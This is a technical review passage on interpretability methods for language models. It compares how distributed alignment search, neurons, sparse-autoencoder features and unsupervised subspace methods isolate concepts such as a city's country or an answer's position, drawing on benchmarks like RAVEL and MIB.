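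The language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* rely on the same principle. OpenAI researchers trained them on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every step, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

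One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark in one coordinate and records its type in another, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The type is as balanced on this task as equality, yet it has its own coordinate.

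A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. When the researchers checked, the model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A description that predicts new errors is much better evidence than a plausible label for a coordinate.

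*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Sparse weights may not be the only cause, because the OpenAI researchers also forced to zero about three quarters of the activations that layers read, compute and write. Some coordinates in the circuits also respond to things outside the task. The researchers have not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

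Ordinary networks can spread a concept over many neurons without penalty, so a concept without its own neuron may be as much a unit as one that has it. The OpenAI researchers have begun to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between them. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose dictionary must suit a sparse computation as well as reconstruct activations. One could train such a pair on the equality task. If equality had its own coordinate in the sparse network, and swapping that coordinate through the bridge had the right effect in the ordinary one, equality's status as a unit would no longer depend on how often it is true.

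## What happens when rotated subspaces, neurons and dictionary features are tested on the same concepts?

The same causal test applies to neurons, dictionary features and rotated subspaces. Each method picks out a part of an activation that might carry a concept. If it does, swapping that part should change the concept and nothing else.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To check a method's proposal that a certain part of the activation carries a city's country, the experimenter runs the language model Llama 2 7B on a text about Paris and replaces that part with its value from a text about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

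The cause score is the share of swaps that give the target attribute its new value, and the isolation score is the share that leave other attributes alone. The final score averages the two. A swap that did nothing would score about 50, because it would preserve every other attribute but never change the target. The table gives results for entities and for prompts that the methods had not seen in training:

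| Part swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected dictionary features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |

Plain DAS is only a little better than doing nothing, because its training here rewarded changes to the target attribute and did not penalise side effects. Swapping its subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS adds the missing penalty:

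Loss = L_cause + average of L_isolation over the other attributes

L_cause is low when the target attribute takes its new value, and L_isolation is low when another attribute keeps its old value. The improvement is larger for new prompts than for new entities, so part of what the search learns is specific to the training entities.

Dictionary features had a disadvantage in this experiment. Huang and colleagues selected them with a classifier that predicted the attribute from the features, but selected neurons by training on the swaps themselves. A feature can predict a city's country without influencing the model's answer.

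Country and language were one of the hardest pairs to separate. Even multi-task DAS could not do it, although it did separate continent from language. The same pairs were hard for all five methods that trained with labels, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the network rather than from a weakness of one method. For example, later layers may compute the language from the country, in which case changing the country should change the language too.

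### The results of MIB

*MIB* makes the comparison fairer in its track for locating causal variables. It uses the swaps to learn a mask for dictionary features and another for unrotated coordinates, and each mask can select any number of them. Both methods therefore benefit from labels, but only DAS can use them to rotate the axes.

Besides city attributes, the track includes the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. If the right answer is option A in the base and the third option in the source, the swap should make the model give the letter of the base's third option. Another variable is the one that people carry when they add 17 and 25. The table gives the IIA at each method's best layer, in percent:

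| Variable | Model | DAS | Unrotated coordinates | Dictionary features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | Gemma 2 2B | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| City's continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| City's country | Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| City's country | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| City's language | Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| City's language | Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
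| Option position, colour questions | Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Option position, colour questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Option position, science questions | Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Option position, science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Carried one | Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 43 | 44 | 35 |
| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

With the results for the answer letter itself included, DAS beats dictionary features in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception is the carried 1 in Gemma, where *MIB* regards every score as no better than chance. Dictionary features beat unrotated coordinates only three times, each by one point.

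The unrotated coordinates here belong to the residual stream, whose design favours no axes. The results therefore provide little evidence about the hidden neurons of MLP layers, which are more plausible natural units. They also count against dictionaries more than they first appear to, because axes that the design doesn't favour did at least as well as directions that an SAE had learned from large amounts of text.

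The gaps are smaller in GPT-2's name task, where *MIB* measures how far the model's logits are from those the causal model predicts. The squared error was 2.20 with DAS and 2.22 with unrotated coordinates for the position of the repeated name, and 2.08 and 2.35 for the name itself. This comparison did not include dictionary features.

### Smaller and newer comparisons

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, found a much wider gap. They tried to change a city's country in the model without changing its continent, and the reverse. At layer 1, DAS scored 94 on the first task, unrotated coordinates scored 71, and four published dictionaries scored between 43 and 73, with a TopK SAE from OpenAI the highest. The mask over unrotated coordinates selected 89% of them, so it almost always changed the country but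 preserved the continent only 46% of the time.

They conclude that GPT-2 has separate linear subspaces for country and continent, and that a dictionary whose features spanned these subspaces could do as well as DAS. But their test was easy for DAS. GPT-2 knew both facts for only 40 cities with single-token names, and the same cities appeared in training and test swaps. In a space of 768 dimensions, some weighted sum can normally separate 40 points however they are labelled. The much lower DAS scores in larger tests are probably a better guide to how well DAS works.

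More flexible versions of DAS score higher still. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding non-linear functions during training raised the best score for a city's country in Llama from 64 to 79. They cite the theorem of Sutter and colleagues and warn that such a method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The simpler of the two new methods, which adds only a tanh to the rotated coordinates, did about as well as the one with an extra neural network.

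In 2026, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, came close to DAS without using labels to learn the units. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides activation space into many regions and describes an activation x in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions of variation around it, and z gives the position along them. Rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves does not change the fit, so the method identifies a local subspace but no particular axes inside it. As in *MIB*, a mask trained on swaps then selects the useful parts.

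| Variable | Model | DAS | MFA | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma 2 2B | 84.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 |
| Continent | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| Country | Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| Country | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 62.8 | 57.6 |
| Language | Gemma 2 2B | 69.7 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| Option position | Gemma 2 2B | 92.0 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
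| Option position | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The region centres alone were enough for the city attributes in Gemma, but using only the centres cut the score for option position from 80 to 39. So a city's continent seems to depend mostly on which region its activation falls in, while option position depends on variation within a region. Because the assignment to regions is non-linear, a good score for MFA does not show that one flat subspace encodes the continent.

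Dictionaries continue to improve, but different scoring rules make it hard to say by how much. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of 0.717 for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. It uses the version of the city test in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs only.

### Why a dictionary may fail where DAS succeeds

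One possible reason is that the dictionary missed the concept. An SAE only approximates the activation, and what it leaves out may carry the concept. An experimenter could check this by replacing activations with their reconstructions and repeating the DAS swap. If the swap stops working, the dictionary has lost the information. Chaudhary and Geiger found that with one dictionary's reconstructions at layer 1, GPT-2 got only about half of the city facts right. But OpenAI's dictionary preserved 95% of them and still scored only 73, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

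The dictionary may also have split the concept among many features. A mask can select all of them, so splitting is a problem only when each feature also carries something else. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "Paris" and another for "Tokyo". Swapping them exchanges the country, the language and everything else about the city. If this is the problem, the selected features should respond to individual cities, and the cities' attributes should change together. Breaking those features into simpler ones, as Leask and colleagues did with "Einstein", should then raise the score. Trying dictionaries from other training runs would also help, since their contents vary.

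*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared dictionary features for images with human labels, then altered the images' representations to test whether the features had the expected effect. Larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better, but the matching features did not always have the expected effect.

Another explanation is that DAS was trained with labels and the dictionary was not. The masks in *MIB* used the same labels to select dictionary features and unrotated coordinates, so a lack of labels cannot explain why dictionaries did no better than unrotated coordinates. It could explain why both did worse than DAS, which also used labels to choose its axes. If so, letting the dictionary's directions move a little during training on the swaps should close most of the gap.

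The kind of label also matters. Huang and colleagues tested a linear method trained on the correct attribute of each city but not on the effects of swaps. It scored 48.8 on new entities, almost the same as the SAE. The advantage of DAS therefore seems to come from training on the effects of its swaps, which makes it harder to tell how much it finds structure already in the network rather than fitting its training data.

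The concept could also be a combination of simpler features, as entailment was in BERT. A dictionary might then have features for the two words but none for the relation between them. If so, swapping all the word features together should work as well as swapping the DAS subspace, and a second search inside that subspace should recover each word. A mask that can include any set of features should also score well, so the low scores in *MIB* are evidence against this explanation, unless the dictionary also lacks the simpler features or mixes them with unrelated ones.

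Country and language may be a case of this kind. If Llama stores a city's identity as a single representation and looks up both attributes later, a subspace found for the country in an early layer will be a subspace for the city. The isolation score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which fits this account but does not explain why language remains hard to separate.

Finally, DAS may have built an effect that the network does not normally produce. The earlier experiments on inflated effects make this a serious possibility, and a good isolation score does not rule it out, because multi-task DAS also trains for isolation. This explanation would be more likely if the same search succeeded on randomised copies of the network, or if the effect disappeared for new cities. If it is correct, even larger or retrained dictionaries should not contain the subspace.

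For the position of the right option, DAS scored 93 in Gemma and whole-state patching only 77, but this comparison does not settle the matter. Whole-state patching also copies the source's answer letter, so it should score lower.

For a city's continent, the least likely of these explanations is that DAS constructed the variable. MFA learned its regions without labels and still reached the same score, which suggests that the activations already had structure for the mask to use. The SAE's failure there probably has more to do with how dictionaries divide up activation space. For option position, DAS leads MFA by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama, but these experiments can't determine whether DAS found more of the variable or fitted it better.

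### Concepts that need more than one dimension

A dictionary feature is a single direction, so it cannot capture a concept that needs several dimensions at once. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition of such concepts. They take the part f of an activation that may carry the concept, rotate and shift it, and divide the new coordinates into two groups:

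(a, b) = Rf + c

The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c meets at least one of two conditions:

1. The two groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
2. The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero.

Latitude and longitude could form a feature of the independent kind. Dog breeds could form the other kind, if each breed has its own axis and a text is about one breed at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation makes it meet either condition.

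A circle is irreducible. If we know the horizontal position of a point on it, the vertical position can have at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and turning the axes makes no difference. Nor can a straight line contain more than two of the circle's points. Real activations rarely fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they do. Their separability index is

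S(f) = the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations

The first index is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another and is zero if they are independent. The second index measures the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a line. An irreducible feature scores high on the first index and low on the second.

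To find candidates without labels, they grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the ones for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 30. In all three, the activations lay in order around a circle. A dictionary can thus contain a two-dimensional concept even if no single feature represents it, and researchers who test features one by one would miss the concept.

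Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?" The researchers moved its activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation, outside the circle's plane, with its average. In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 has similar circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model can use it to answer these questions.

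They also compared two ways of finding the plane in Mistral. They fitted one plane using the correct days as labels and took the other from the dictionary groups, without labels. At layer 8, the labelled plane shifted the logit difference between the old and new answers to −2.58 on average, and the unlabelled plane shifted it to −2.01. Negative values favour the new answer. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the labelled plane gave 0.03 and the unlabelled plane gave −2.32. This is encouraging evidence for the unlabelled plane, though they still used labels to locate each day within it.

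The paper describes its definition as statistical and not dependent on interventions. The definition can also allow more than one choice of parts without determining which to use. For example, the square of activations in the pairwise circuit can be reduced to the two equalities, which are independent, or, after a 45-degree rotation, to mixtures of them, which meet the second condition.

### Dividing the whole space without labels

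Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for a rotation that divides an entire activation space into subspaces. They start by observing that many concepts exclude each other. For example, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under", but not both. A network can safely store such alternatives in one small subspace, even along overlapping directions. Concepts that often occur together, such as the previous word and the topic, need separate subspaces.

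Their method, neighbor distance minimization, works as follows:

1. Collect many activations, rotate them by a matrix R, and divide the new coordinates into equal blocks, of 32 coordinates each in GPT-2.
2. In each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour, looking only at the coordinates in that block.
3. Adjust R so that these distances become smaller on average.
4. After many such steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, and merge pairs that still share a lot for their size.
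5. Continue until no pair is above the threshold.

If n*(s) is the nearest neighbour of activation n in block s, the method minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ distance(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, hₙ*₍ₛ₎⁽ˢ⁾)

where N is the number of activations. Suppose three alternatives lie along different directions in a horizontal plane and two others along the vertical axis. With the right division, the points in the plane fall on three lines and have close neighbours. If a block instead combines the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the points spread out over a whole plane and the distances grow.

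The distances are a rough measure of entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a block. A rotation cannot change the entropy of the whole activation, so reducing the entropies of the blocks also reduces

total correlation = sum of the block entropies − entropy of the whole

which is zero when the blocks are independent. In the square of equalities, it is 0 with one block for each equality and 1 bit on the turned axes, so this measure, like description length, prefers the equalities to their mixtures.

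### The test on known circuits

Huang and Hahn tested the method at places in GPT-2 where earlier researchers had established what information the model uses. Four tests use the name task and concern the previous word, the position of the repeated name (at two layers) and the name itself. The fifth uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 32. In each test, they replaced the value of one subspace at a time with its value from an altered text and measured how much the answer changed.

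If a subspace corresponds to a variable, it should account for most of the effect. In the test with years, the method divided the activation space into 13 subspaces. Swapping one of these, which had 64 dimensions, lowered the probability of a valid year by about 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points, from a subspace with twice as many dimensions.

Huang and Hahn summarise such results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all of it. They also calculate it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, because a large subspace could win by containing everything. The averages over all tests were:

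| How the subspaces were chosen | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Groups of dictionary features | 0.56 |
| Directions of largest variance, in two arrangements | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Original axes | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. They trained the method without labels but used them indirectly, by trying 24 settings and reporting the one that did best on these tests. The other settings scored as low as 0.52. Still, 22 of the 24 beat the dictionary groups, so this selection does not fully explain the advantage. For the name itself, though, the dictionary groups concentrated the raw effect better, with 0.74 against 0.50.

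The method also gave sensible results in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After reading that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model can repeat "Literature" or answer "Physics" from memory. Across such prompts, it repeated the text's answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the activation in one subspace with its value from a text about an invented person raised that rate to 100%, as expected if the subspace carries remembered facts. Replacing the activation in the same subspace had no such effect when only the earlier mention of the person differed.

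In its current form, the method cannot isolate some variables. When it starts with blocks of 32 coordinates, it cannot separate two variables within the same block. It also assumes that subspaces are perpendicular, and it is designed to keep related information together. Huang and Hahn decided against using the city attributes in the usual way because a city's country and continent are so closely related that the method might merge them. So if DAS found a subspace for country that was missing from their division, that would not be evidence against DAS.

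### Why agreement between the methods would matter

DAS and an unlabelled search such as neighbor distance minimization are likely to make different mistakes. DAS is fitted to the answers that its swaps are supposed to produce, so it can exploit a direction that the network does not normally use. Neighbor distance minimization uses only natural activations, so it cannot fit the answers, but it may pick up patterns in the text that have no influence on the network's output. A DAS swap can test whether a pattern has that influence.

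If both methods found the same subspace, it would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of either. The concept could be swapped separately, and the activations themselves would distinguish its subspace from other rotations. That would be a reason to call the concept basic, which a high IIA alone cannot provide.

Similar scores are not enough, because two methods can score equally well by changing different parts of an activation. One has to compare the subspaces. If P and Q are the matrices that project activations onto a DAS subspace of k dimensions and an unlabelled subspace of m dimensions, their overlap is

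overlap = trace(PQ)/k

The overlap is 1 if the DAS subspace lies entirely inside the other subspace, and averages m/d if the other is a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. A single DAS direction would have an average overlap of only 8% with a random 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so an overlap of 90% would be striking. Agreement is less informative when the unlabelled subspace is large, since it can contain the DAS direction along with much else.

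The two methods could still agree only because both follow a pattern that the network inherits from its input, so researchers should run the same comparison on a network with random weights. Agreement also would not show that the concept is indivisible, because an unlabelled subspace may contain several variables. The equality network would be a good place to try the comparison, with starting blocks of one or two coordinates instead of 32, because one rotated coordinate already carries most of each equality there.
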